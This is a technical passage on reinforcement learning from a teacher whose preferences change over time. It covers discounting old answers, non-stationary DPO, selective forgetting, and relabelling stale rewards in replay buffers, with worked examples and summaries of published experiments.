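Twenty sessions is more than many experiments ever have. In the earlier example, the program spends 1,000 queries over ten sessions and the teacher changes with three sessions to go. At the end of the budget, the store holds 700 old answers and 300 new ones. Keeping everything leaves the fitted difference at +0.8, and a discount of 0.9 leaves it at +0.3, still on the wrong side. The five-session window gets to −0.4. A discount therefore has to suit the number of sessions that remain after a change, which nobody knows in advance. (For the run without any change, the same discount would have cost almost nothing: ten sessions have an effective sample of 9.2.)

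Discarding the old answers gives the best result in the table, but it can also go wrong in the most ways. A fit to 100 answers has a standard error about three times as large as a fit to 1,000, so the model gets the direction right but much of the detail wrong. A false alarm makes the program discard good data. If the alarm is late, the program pools old and new answers until it sounds, then has to guess where to cut. Cutting too early keeps stale answers, while cutting too late discards some of the scarce new ones. Most of the discarded answers may also still be correct. If the change reverses the teacher's ordering on a fifth of the pairs, about 800 of 1,000 old answers concern pairs that the teacher still orders the same way.

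Repeating old queries shows which of the teacher's earlier answers still hold, so those answers need not be discarded. The repeated queries can also be used to check whether the teacher's preferences have changed, but they leave fewer queries for feedback on the agent's current behaviour.

### Non-stationary direct preference optimisation

The best evidence for discounting comes from language models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the teacher's answers, without a separate reward model. The teacher compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response, times a constant, serves as that response's reward.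 Putting these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the usual cross-entropy loss.

Their variant, non-stationary DPO, attaches a time step t to each answer and multiplies its loss by a discount:

loss = −Σ d^(T − t − 1) log P(preferred over rejected)

T is the present time, and d is the discount. When d = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues write the discount as γ, a symbol that usually stands for the discount on future rewards in this field.

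They also prove a bound on the regret, meaning how much expected reward the trained model loses against the best model for the teacher's present preference. The true parameters may move suddenly or slowly, as long as the total distance they travel stays below a known limit B. Every time step must contribute some minimum number of answers, the reference model's responses must cover the possibilities well enough, and the model must be log-linear, which is much simpler than a real language model. With p parameters, T steps and n answers, the discount is

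d = 1 − √(B / (pT))

and the regret is at most of the order of p √B / n^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. Standard methods for a constant preference achieve n^(−1/2). To halve the bound, a learner facing drift needs sixteen times as many answers instead of four times.

The limit B matters more than it appears to from the formula. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to the number of steps, and therefore to n, so the bound increases with more data. The theorem gives a useful guarantee when a limited amount of change occurs somewhere in a large dataset, but not when the teacher's preferences never stop changing.

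The first experiment is synthetic. The true parameters stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate during the next 33 and then stay fixed again until step 100, with 20 answers per step. Discounts from 0.5 to 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy on current preferences, and the formula above gives about 0.94 for this case. Sliding windows reached similar accuracy but took more training steps, and their results depended more on the chosen length. A window of ten steps slowed learning, while windows much longer than the final stable period included old answers that contradicted newer ones.

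The other experiments train Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. In one, the answers to survey questions drift from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted version predicted the final opinions with more than 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Including the time step in the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend itself, made no meaningful difference.

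In another experiment, one automatic judge supplied the answers up to step 50, 65 or 80 out of 100, and a judge with different preferences supplied the rest. Discounted training's lead over ordinary DPO grew to as much as 20 percentage points when the judges disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, because discounting gives recent answers more weight. If the switch comes after step 80, only a fifth of the answers are current, but they carry about 65% of the total weight with the discount of 0.95 that Son and colleagues used here. Without a switch, discounted training did as well as ordinary DPO.

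The results for sudden switches between a judge of helpfulness and a judge of safety are less convincing, because the discount was calculated from the true changepoint. A program that knew the changepoint could discard everything before it. The results with a fixed discount of 0.95 don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

These results support only the weighting of answers. The dataset is fixed, so the learner never chooses a query or waits for a feedback session. There is also no replay buffer holding rewards from an earlier fit, or critic that has to unlearn old values. Son and colleagues expect the method to extend to data that arrive over time but leave that to future work. The preference changes are simulated, although the opinions in the survey experiment came from real people.

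### What remains in the network

Discarding old answers doesn't remove their influence if training continues from the current network, because its parameters have already been fitted to them. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how much influence remains in a similar situation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model by DPO on one objective, then on answers about a second objective alone, and tested it on both after each stage. Their main measure, the margin, is how much more the trained model favours the better response than the original model did.

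The clearest conflict was between helpfulness and harmlessness in a widely used dataset, HH-RLHF.

| Order of training | First objective: margin after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Change | Accuracy on the second objective at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | −23.6% | 57.8% |
| Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | −68.8% | 59.7% |

The amount of forgetting depended heavily on which objective came first. In both orders, continuing to train the old model on new answers also seems to have given a worse fit to the new objective than starting without the old model. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.1% when the model trained on it first, but only 57.8% when the model had already trained on harmlessness. Accuracy on harmlessness was 67.0% when it came first and 59.7% when it came second.

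Bhandari and colleagues treat forgetting as damage, because a company wants its chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. When a teacher has changed, the reward model should lose the old margin, and a drop of only 23.6% would be worrying. The comparison is limited because no pair in their two datasets had opposite answers, so the second stage never directly contradicted the first. The gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles, so the new training pushed neither for nor against the old objective. If a teacher's trade-off reversed, the new gradients would oppose the old ones on the affected pairs, and the old preference would probably fade faster.

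Forgetting wasn't universal either. Training on honesty after instruction following improved instruction following. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, later training on helpfulness did not reduce harmlessness. In the reverse order, the margin for helpfulness rose but its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, so whether the model forgot depends on the measure. Each result comes from one model and one random seed, and the number of parameters trained was only about 1% of the number in the full model.

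Low-rank adaptation is a common technique that freezes a network and trains a small correction to its weight matrices. *FLoRA* (2025) applies it to robots' reward models, to adapt them to a new preference without losing what they learned from earlier answers. This makes sense when the new preference is a variation on the old one, such as a different style of closing the same drawer. If the teacher now wants the opposite, the correction has to cancel some of what the frozen network learned.

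### Forgetting only what has changed

Suppose a robot's teacher stops caring about speed but still prefers any gait to stumbling. Ideally, the learner would drop the old answers comparing sprinting with ambling and keep the ones comparing either gait with stumbling. Windows and discounts can't do this because they filter or weight answers only by age.

*PEARL* (November 2026) tests a form of selective forgetting in a contextual bandit, which is simpler than reinforcement learning because the system's choices don't affect later rounds. In each round, the system picks one of four responses from different language models for a user and sees a rating for that response only. The ratings come from 1,500 people in PRISM, a public dataset.

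The system predicts the ratings with a neural network and keeps a matrix that records how much evidence it has in each direction of the network's feature space. A bonus encourages the system to try options for which it has little evidence. Normally the evidence only accumulates, so once the system has plenty of ratings for, say, detailed responses, the bonus for them stays small even if the user stops liking them.

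PEARL adds a step after each rating. If the prediction error exceeds that user's running average, the algorithm adds uncertainty back along the direction of the features that produced the error, in proportion to the squared error. The uncertainty can never rise above its starting value, and other directions stay as they were. This is meant to be more efficient than uniform forgetting. If preferences shift in s out of D directions, uniform forgetting has to add about D/s times as much total uncertainty to get the same effect in those s directions. With 128 directions and a shift in about five of them, the factor is roughly 25.

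In the main test, half the users reverse their ratings, so their best response becomes their worst. After ten passes through the data, the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows.

| How the system forgets | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Selectively (PEARL) | 0.641 |
| Full reset when errors rise | 0.621 |
| Not at all, with the same exploration rule | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
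| Discount of 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window (1,000 interactions) | 0.560 |
| Random choice of response | 0.542 |

Uniform forgetting did worse than no forgetting in three of these four cases. The window probably did worst because the data are so sparse. With 1,500 users, a window of 1,000 interactions contains less than one per user on average.

Several details weaken the case for selectivity itself. The argument is about a user who changes in some respects but not others, whereas the test reverses every rating from some users, so it mostly shows that the system can tell changed users from unchanged ones. Adding uncertainty after every rating, without checking for a surprising error, scored 0.637, almost as much as the full method. In the test with a gradual shift, selective forgetting beat no forgetting by only 0.002.

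PEARL also differs from a reward model fitted to comparisons. It changes how readily the system retries options and doesn't delete or down-weight any rating, though its network retrains on the latest 2,000 observations, which is a kind of sliding window. A direct counterpart for a reward model would reduce the weight of old answers that conflict with new answers on similar pairs. That would need some protection against random mistakes, since a single slip by the teacher would otherwise wipe out good answers.

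### Recording the trade-off with each answer

Old and new answers conflict only because the store leaves out the reason for them. For example, "the sprint is better than the amble" contradicts "the amble is better than the sprint", but the two are compatible if the first applies when speed has 80% of the weight and the second when it has 20%.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, store each answer together with the trade-off weights w under which the teacher gave it. Their reward model outputs one number per objective instead of a single reward. Write R(A) for the list of these numbers summed over segment A, with later steps slightly discounted. The predicted chance is then

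P(A over B, given w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · [R(A) − R(B)]))

Fitting proceeds as before, by cross-entropy over all stored answers. The gait example shows what happens to the conflict. Under the old weights (0.8, 0.2), the teacher's answers put the sprint 1.8 ahead of the amble. Under the new weights (0.2, 0.8), they put it 1.8 behind. If x is the difference in speed and y the difference in energy saving, the two sets of answers give

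0.8x + 0.2y = 1.8

0.2x + 0.8y = −1.8

The only solution is x = 3 and y = −3, which are the true differences in the table of gaits. The weighted model uses both sets of answers to work out the two objectives separately, so it can predict answers under weights the teacher has never used. A pooled fit would have averaged the two sets and predicted almost no preference.

This works only if the stored answers cover different weights. Before the change, the program has only the first equation, so it can't distinguish the true differences from, for instance, x = 1.8 and y = 1.8, which would put the sprint 1.8 ahead under the new weights as well. Mu, Luan and Jia avoid this problem by having the teacher answer every query under ten sets of weights. With 300 pairs per feedback session, that makes 3,000 answers. A script supplies them instantly, but a person taking three to five seconds per answer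 would need about two and a half to four hours per session. That person would also have to judge each pair as somebody who cares 30% about speed, then as somebody who cares 70%.

The algorithm, Pb-MORL, matched an agent trained on the true rewards in average utility on two of three small benchmark tasks and came close on the third. It outperformed that agent at managing an energy store and at driving on a simulated motorway. Mu, Luan and Jia credit the flexibility of preferences for this. That can't be the whole explanation, because the script computed its answers from the same true rewards and so gave Pb-MORL no information that the other agent lacked. The learned rewards may have been easier to optimise.

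For a changing teacher, the important assumption is what the paper calls consistency: under fixed weights, the teacher's preference between two segments never changes. Preferences can change only when the weights w change, and somebody has to tell the program their current value. This is realistic for an operator who turns a dial from "fast" to "economical", or for weights that follow the price of electricity. It is much less realistic for a person whose priorities shift without an announcement. If the recorded weights stay at (0.8, 0.2) while the teacher moves to (0.2, 0.8), the new answers are stored with the wrong weights, and the model again averages contradictory answers.

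### Inferring the preference from recent examples

If nobody can state the weights, a model might infer the preference from the teacher's latest answers. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on answers from many simulated or real people with different preferences. At test time, it predicts a new person's next answer from a handful of their previous ones, without any change to its parameters. If a teacher's preferences changed, the program would only have to replace the examples in the input.

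Binary answers were a weak basis for this. On synthetic data, a small transformer (GPT-2) predicted 92.5% of answers correctly for people like those in its training data, but only 69.4% for people with clearly different preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer, which averages the examples and then applies one fixed linear map, can stay biased however many examples it gets. Answers depend on the difference in utility through an S-shaped curve, so the average distorts the person's preference, and no single linear map can correct the distortion for everyone.

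They overstate the result by describing it as a limit of binary comparisons themselves. A Bradley–Terry teacher chooses the higher-utility option more often when the difference in utility is larger, so an ordinary refit to enough varied answers recovers the preference. The proof shows what this simplified network loses by skipping the refit.

Response times help because people decide faster when one option is much better. In the standard model, evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold. With suitable units, the difference in utility equals half the average answer (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time. Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar preferences from 69.4% to 87.5%. On a dataset of 42 people's real food choices, with 16 examples from each new group, it rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. The higher figure is still modest, since guessing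 would score 50%.

Sun and colleagues test adaptation to new people, but not to one person whose preferences change. In that case, the program would still have to choose how many recent answers to show the transformer. Sixteen examples that span a changepoint would mix old and new preferences, while four examples, which gave 60.5% on the food choices, provide little information about any preference.

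## Recomputing the rewards in the replay buffer

Even if refitting makes the reward model match what the teacher now wants, the critic learns from the rewards stored in the replay buffer. Until the program recomputes them, most of those rewards still come from models fitted before the teacher's preference changed.

### What stale rewards teach the critic

The critic's target, r + γV(s′), contains the stored reward r. Take a transition that scores 2 on speed and −1 on energy saving. Under the teacher's old weights (0.8, 0.2) it is worth

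0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4

and under the new weights (0.2, 0.8) it is worth

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4

Now suppose the buffer holds many transitions so similar that the critic can't tell them apart, and nine in ten still have the old reward. A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so the critic learns an immediate reward of

0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 1.22

The teacher now dislikes this behaviour, but the critic's value estimate for it is almost as high as before. The error also adds up over time. If the robot can repeat the transition indefinitely, its true return at γ = 0.99 is −40, while the critic's estimate approaches 122.

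Because the utility is a weighted sum, averaging the rewards is the same as averaging the weights. The critic is therefore learning from rewards with average weights of (0.74, 0.26), which the teacher never had. If a share p of the rewards is old, the average weight on speed is 0.2 + 0.6p. With the gait scores used earlier, the sprint remains the best gait until p falls below 78%, and the amble becomes the best only when p falls below 22%. Suppose the teacher changes at step 150,000, the buffer never discards anything, and every new transition gets a correct reward. The sprint then stops being the best gait around step 193,000, and the amble becomes the best around step 675,000.

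Even this assumes, optimistically, that old and new rewards are evenly mixed. New transitions come only from the robot's current gait. While it sprints, the reward for sprinting gradually falls from 4.2 to its new value of 1.8. The old trotting transitions still have a reward of 3.8, so the robot switches to the trot, whose reward then falls to 3.2. The amble is now worth 3.6, but its transitions from early exploration still have the old reward of 2.4, so the robot will keep trotting unless it happens to try ambling again.

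Stale rewards can distort the critic's estimates even if the teacher never changes, because two reward models can fit the same preferences equally well and still differ by a constant. If the latest model gives every step 0.3 more than the one before, the return of behaviour with recent rewards can look up to 30 higher simply because the behaviour is recent. Lee and colleagues keep their reward model's output between −1 and 1, which limits these jumps but doesn't prevent them.

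### Relabelling in PEBBLE

PEBBLE overwrites the stored rewards after every refit. The table shows what each step of its loop does to them.

| Step | What the program does | Rewards in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Initialise | Creates the networks and an empty store of answers | None |
| Explore | Lets the agent act for 10,000 steps | Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states |
| Query | Every 20,000 steps, puts a batch of segment pairs to the teacher and stores the answers | Unchanged |
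| Fit | Trains the reward model on random batches of all stored answers | Unchanged, and now stale |
| Relabel | Runs the new model on every stored state and action | All from the current model |
| Act | Adds new transitions, with rewards from the current model | All from the current model |
| Train | Updates critic and actor on random batches, then keeps acting and training until the next feedback session | All from the current model |

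The first relabelling replaces the exploration bonuses, so the agent can learn the teacher's task from 10,000 transitions it collected before the teacher answered any queries. Relabelling also helps after a changepoint, because the agent can still learn about the new preference from what it did under the old one. However, relabelling doesn't change the critic's parameters, so the critic's value estimates lag behind the new rewards for a while.

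Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on the four-legged walking task, with 1,400 queries and ten runs per variant. They started from a version with neither relabelling nor an exploration phase, then added relabelling, then exploration. With 70 queries per session, the budget lasts 20 sessions, so without relabelling the buffer could hold rewards from 20 different reward models. Lee and colleagues call the improvement from relabelling significant, but they show it only as learning curves and don't quantify it. Adding the exploration phase improved performance further.

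Relabelling should matter more after the teacher's preferences change, because the old rewards are then wrong in a consistent direction. This experiment can't confirm that, because its teacher stayed constant.

### Later tests

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests the effect of leaving part of the buffer stale. The method starts the buffer with 50,000 transitions from a poor policy, usually a random one, and gives them all a reward of zero. It normally relabels these transitions along with the rest of the buffer. Leaving the zeros in place hurt performance on a two-legged walking task.

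The frozen rewards were close to the true rewards, because random behaviour earns almost nothing on this task. They also made up only about a tenth of the data by the end of the 500,000-step run. They still did harm, which is striking, but the paper shows this for one task only, with a teacher who rated single segments instead of comparing pairs. In another test, the researchers gave zero rewards to transitions from a fully trained agent, and the method failed. This test is closer to what happens after a changepoint, when behaviour that the teacher now likes may have a low stored reward.

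In *LEMUR*, by contrast, Adikari and colleagues saw only a modest drop when they removed relabelling.

The largest effect comes from a setting in which rewards are missing, not outdated. In *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an agent five tasks in a row, each with two objectives. The agent received true rewards only for the current task's objectives but was tested on every objective it had met so far. Their method, CORe3, trains a reward model on the true rewards while they are available and later uses its predictions to fill in the missing ones. The table shows hypervolume relative to the same agent without predicted rewards. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied the agent's trade-offs are.

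| Benchmark | Without predicted rewards | With predicted rewards | With true rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid world | 1.00 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Four-legged robot | 1.00 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| One-legged robot | 1.00 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

Predicted rewards worked nearly as well as true ones on three of the four benchmarks. These gains are probably larger than what relabelling would achieve after preferences change, because the weaker agent had no reward for the earlier objectives. An outdated reward is often still partly right. The agent also knew when each task began, and its reward model learned from exact rewards instead of comparisons.

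Another technique, also called relabelling, changes the trade-off weights stored with a transition but not the rewards. *Hindsight Preference Replay* (2026) uses it to train policies that take the weights as an input. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it can severely reduce final performance, by 2.87 standard deviations for a simulated swimmer and 4.03 for a running robot. Neither prioritised sampling nor the design of the buffer explained the loss. These results don't count against recomputing rewards, which leaves the weights unchanged.

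### Three ways to implement it

The program can recompute every reward in the buffer after each refit, as PEBBLE and LEMUR do. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) does this too, and also lets the teacher, who scores whole trajectories, revise earlier scores after a change of mind. The next refit and relabelling carry the revision into the agent's training data. In offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, one relabelling pass is enough. *PrefMoE* (2026) fits a reward model to a fixed set of human answers, uses it to assign a reward to every stored transition, and then trains the policy.

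Alternatively, the program can compute rewards only when it draws a batch. CORe3 does this, and *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) also relabels when sampling, to reuse experience across tasks. This usually takes at least as much computation as rewriting the whole buffer, because the program draws the same transitions repeatedly. With N transitions in the buffer, K steps between refits, and one batch of B transitions per step, rewriting the buffer takes N evaluations of the reward model per refit, and computing on demand takes K × B.

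In PEBBLE's walking experiments, K is 20,000 and B is 1,024, so computing rewards on demand would take about 20 million evaluations between refits. Rewriting the buffer takes at most about 400,000, even at the last feedback session. Computing on demand can take fewer evaluations if refits are very frequent. With a refit every 500 steps and a million stored transitions, it takes about half a million evaluations, while rewriting takes a million. The difference in computation rarely decides the choice, since the reward networks are smaller than the critic, with 256 units per layer compared with 1,024.

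A third option is to store the objective values, such as (2, −1), and multiply them by the current weights. This needs no reward model for the old transitions and makes their rewards exactly right as soon as the program has the new weights. But it requires objectives that the program can measure. A robot can record its speed and power consumption, but not whether its gait looks natural. The program also has to learn the new weights, although estimating two weights takes far fewer answers than fitting a network.

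Objective values predicted by a learned model become stale when the model is next refit, and they may also be wrong under very different weights. Adikari and colleagues' reward models predict each objective separately, but the buffer stores only the sum weighted by the teacher's usual preferences. Storing the separate values would let the program reweight them after a change in preferences. However, the queries vary the weights only slightly around the teacher's own, and Adikari and colleagues warn that they provide little information about weights further away. With their settings, if a teacher's weight on speed is 0.8, the weights used in the queries have a standard deviation of about 0.07 around that value, so a change to 0.2 is more than eight standard deviations away.

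| Method | Cost | What it needs | Likely bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole buffer | N evaluations per refit | Access to every copy of the data | A second buffer, such as one for recent trajectories, keeps its old rewards |
| Compute when drawing a batch | K × B evaluations between refits | Stored states and actions | The critic's training also adjusts the reward model, to make its own targets easier to predict |
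| Reweight objective values | One weighted sum per transition | Measured objectives and current weights | Part of the program keeps using the old weights |

### Other numbers computed from old rewards

A program can replace every stored reward and still train on the old preference, because other stored numbers may depend on those rewards.

Multi-step returns are one example. Some agents train the critic on the sum of several rewards plus the estimated value of a later state, and some programs store the sum of the rewards as a single number. If the transition (2, −1) occurs three times in a row, the discounted sum is 4.16 under the old weights and −1.19 under the new ones. If the program replaces only the first reward, the sum is 2.36, which still has the wrong sign. To compute the correct sum, the program has to keep all three states and actions and recompute each reward.

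Prioritised replay has a similar problem. It draws some transitions more often than others, usually those with a large temporal-difference error. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, write this error as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the priority as (|δ| + ε)^α, where ε is a small constant and α sets how strongly the errors influence sampling. Suppose a transition had an error of −0.1 before its reward fell from 1.4 to −0.4. The error is now −1.9. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.7, the values they use in their own method, the program should draw this transition about seven times as often as before. But programs commonly update a priority only when they draw the transition, so the rewards that have changed most may wait longest for the critic to learn them. Kauvar and colleagues saw no harm from outdated priorities in their experiments, whose changes were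 to the environment. They suggest recalculating all priorities from time to time, and straight after relabelling is an obvious moment to do it.

A program that rescales rewards to a fixed mean and spread also has to recompute the mean and spread of the unscaled rewards from the relabelled buffer. Otherwise, it will scale the new rewards using the statistics of the old ones.

### What relabelling cannot repair

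Relabelling can't add behaviour that the buffer doesn't contain. If the robot has sprinted for so long that a sliding-window buffer has dropped its early exploration, the buffer has no ambling transitions left to relabel. The critic then has to extrapolate the value of ambling from other behaviour. The gap also affects queries, because most systems build them from stored trajectories, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

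Adikari and colleagues draw every query from a separate buffer that they fill during the initial exploration phase (with 100,000 steps on their running-robot task). This keeps a wide range of behaviour available for queries throughout training, but the teacher never sees clips of what the agent learns after that phase.

CLEAR, an earlier method that replays transitions from all previous tasks, improved hypervolume over the agent without predicted rewards by 122% on average, compared with 293% for CORe3. Li and colleagues attribute CLEAR's weaker results to its replayed transitions, which they say don't show how to trade off objectives that came from different tasks. This may be part of the reason, but CLEAR also can't fill in missing rewards. CORe3 empties its buffer at the start of each task, so it has less old behaviour to learn from and still does better. The comparison is therefore stronger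 evidence for recomputing rewards than for keeping a varied buffer.

The reward model may also be wrong about old states. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the damage this can do. Let δ now be the largest error in any objective's predicted reward, over all states and actions. With weights that sum to 1, the predicted reward for a single step is off by at most δ, so the predicted return of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the model underrates the truly best policy by that much and overrates the policy it picks by the same amount. The agent therefore loses at most

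2δ / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy for the true reward. At γ = 0.99 this is 200δ. If the reward model still predicts 1.4 for a transition that is now worth −0.4, δ is at least 1.8 and the agent could lose up to 360. Repeating that transition forever brings a return of 140 under the old weights and −40 under the new ones, a difference of only 180, so the bound guarantees nothing useful until the model has learned the new preference. It also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the predicted rewards, which is difficult if the buffer has no examples of it.

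Relabelling can make the rewards in the buffer less accurate. Suppose the program discards all old answers after detecting a change, then refits the reward model to 100 new comparisons between sprints. None of these comparisons include stumbling, so the refitted model might give it a high reward. Relabelling would then overwrite the old low reward, which the new teacher would have agreed with. An ensemble of reward models can reveal some of these cases, because freshly initialised models tend to give different rewards to states that none of the answers cover.

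### Emptying the buffer instead

The simplest way to remove old rewards is to delete the transitions that contain them. Kauvar and colleagues tried this with an agent that learns a model of its environment from the replay buffer and explores out of curiosity, without any external reward. The agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. It was about ten times slower to start interacting with the ball than an agent that had the ball from the beginning, although it often had the ball in view. Most of its training batches still showed the empty arena.

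Emptying the buffer when the ball appeared made the agent much faster, although they ran this version only twice and the original agent seven times. They advise against using it in general because it requires detecting changepoints accurately, and a false alarm destroys valuable data. Even a well-timed deletion can cause forgetting. In another experiment, they removed the ball after a million steps and emptied the buffer at the same time, and the agent's predictions about scenes with the ball became far worse.

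Their alternative, Curious Replay, keeps all the data but favours transitions that the agent has rarely trained on or predicts badly. With this method, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than the original agent, and showed no sign of forgetting it later. Kauvar and colleagues note that they haven't adapted the method to changing rewards.

There is less reason to empty the buffer when only the teacher's preference has changed, because the stored states and actions are still correct. Emptying it at step 150,000 would discard nearly as much experience as Haarnoja and colleagues' four-legged robot needed to learn to walk, probably including the only examples of ambling.

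A closer parallel is *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), in which the reward itself changed in one part of the environment. The agent, DreamerV2, learned to predict rewards from its replay buffer. It kept overestimating the changed reward while the old data remained in the buffer. Emptying the buffer when the reward changed made the agent forget the rewards everywhere else, because it was collecting new data only in the affected area.

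Relabelling avoids this dilemma in the replay buffer because the correct rewards come from outside the buffer. But the reward model learns from the stored answers, so training it still involves a choice between distortion and forgetting.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a compromise in which each new transition replaces the oldest ones near it and the rest of the buffer is kept. A similar rule could remove an old answer when the teacher gives a new one about similar segments. Nobody has to detect the change, but stale data remain in the buffer for states the agent no longer visits. For example, a robot that only sprints would never replace its old data about ambling.

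### Training that keeps no old rewards

On-policy algorithms avoid stale rewards almost entirely. They collect a set of transitions with the current policy, compute the rewards, update the policy and discard the data. For comparison with PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. On the four-legged robot, it collected 8,000 transitions per round, from 16 simulated robots running 500 steps each. After the reward model is refit, at most 8,000 transitions can still have old rewards, compared with several hundred thousand in a replay buffer.

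An on-policy agent discards old experience, so it needs to collect far more. When Adikari and colleagues replaced the off-policy algorithm in LEMUR with PPO, the agent learned far more slowly within the same number of steps. A PPO agent with access to the true rewards was also much slower, which suggests that the slow learning comes from discarding experience and has little to do with errors in the learned reward. In Lee and colleagues' walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched an off-policy agent trained on the true reward, while a PPO agent with learned rewards fell short of PPO with true rewards, even with up to 2,100 queries.

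An on-policy agent also keeps no data from behaviour it has given up. After the preference changes, all its rewards soon reflect the new one, but a robot that only sprints has to rediscover by chance how to walk slowly. Neither comparison changed the teacher's preference during training, so neither shows which kind of agent would recover sooner.

Much of the training of language models on human feedback is on-policy too. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and the training program uses the scores to update the language model, which then writes new responses. When the reward model changes, the new version scores the next set of responses, so no stored rewards need relabelling.

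Some systems, however, keep old responses. *ARPO* (2025) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. In its simplest form, GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the agent can't learn from them, so ARPO stores successful attempts and adds them to later groups. This raised the success rate on the kinds of task used in training from 68.8% to 81.25%.

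In ARPO, an attempt that once succeeded still counts as a success later. If the reward came from a teacher's changing preference, the program would have to score the stored attempts again and recompute the group averages. Suppose a group has three new attempts with a reward of 0 and a stored one with a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so training makes the stored attempt more likely. If the teacher would now give it 0 as well, the group should have no effect on training, but the old score pushes the agent towards the old preference.

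The store contains only attempts that earned a high reward at the time. Rescoring them can show that some are no longer good, but it can't recover attempts that the program threw away and the teacher would now prefer.

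## Why training is unstable just after a change

Suppose a teacher who wanted a robot to run fast now wants it to save energy. The program has queried the teacher again, refitted the reward model and relabelled the buffer, so every stored reward comes from the latest model. The robot will still sprint on its next step, and its behaviour may get worse before it gets better, because four parts of the system are still out of date and each passes its errors on to another.

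The reward model has learned from few new answers, so the relabelled rewards are only partly right. The critic learns from those rewards, but it starts with value estimates learned from the old ones. The actor is trained to choose actions the critic values highly, so it won't shift towards ambling until the critic ranks ambling higher. After long training, the actor's random choices are also mostly small variations on a sprint, so the robot keeps collecting data about sprinting. If the teacher changes at step 150,000 and the buffer discards nothing, new transitions make up only 12% of it 20,000 steps later, and few of them show anything but sprinting. Programs that draw queries from recent behaviour then have no ambling to show the teacher, so the reward model learns little about it.

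Errors can also grow through this loop. If the refitted model overrates an odd movement, the critic raises that movement's value, the actor produces more of it, and the buffer fills with it. The teacher cannot correct this until the next feedback session.

### How far the critic has to move

Let Δ be the largest amount by which the reward of any state and action has changed. A fixed policy visits the same states and takes the same actions under either reward, so its return changes by at most

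Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

Now take the best policy for the old reward. Under the new reward it still earns at least its old value minus Δ/(1 − γ), and the best policy for the new reward earns at least as much as that. The same argument works with old and new swapped. The two optimal values of any state therefore satisfy

|V*new(s) − V*old(s)| ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

If the largest change is 1.8, as when a transition's reward falls from 1.4 to −0.4, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 180. The return of a robot that could only repeat that transition would fall by exactly this amount, from 140 to −40.

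The critic closes this gap slowly because its target, r + γV(s′), contains its own old estimate. Imagine exact updates, in which one sweep moves every state and action all the way to its target. The new reward in the target is correct, so the only remaining error is γ times the error at the next state. Each sweep therefore shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ:

error after n sweeps ≤ 0.99ⁿ × 180

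In the worst case, the first sweep reduces the error of 180 by only 1.8. Halving the error takes 69 sweeps, and reducing it to 1% takes 459. For the robot stuck in its one transition, the value estimate stays positive until sweep 150, although the teacher dislikes every step.

A large error in the values need not cause bad behaviour, because the actor only needs the right ranking of actions. Treat the gait scores from earlier as rewards per step, so that sprinting falls from 4.2 to 1.8 and ambling rises from 2.4 to 3.6. If the robot can change gait freely at every step, both choices lead to the same next state, whose old value is 420. After one sweep, the critic's estimates are

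sprint now: 1.8 + 0.99 × 420 = 417.6

amble now: 3.6 + 0.99 × 420 = 419.4

The amble is already ahead, even though both estimates are far above the true optimal value of 360. The outcome is different if the robot has to commit to one gait, for example because it must choose between two separate tracks. Then the values of the two tracks after n sweeps are

sprint: 180 + 240 × 0.99ⁿ

amble: 360 − 120 × 0.99ⁿ

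and the amble overtakes only at sweep 69. A real robot is somewhere in between, since slowing from a sprint to an amble takes a few awkward steps. Even in the easy case, the amble leads by 1.8 in about 420, or 0.4%, and a network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than that.

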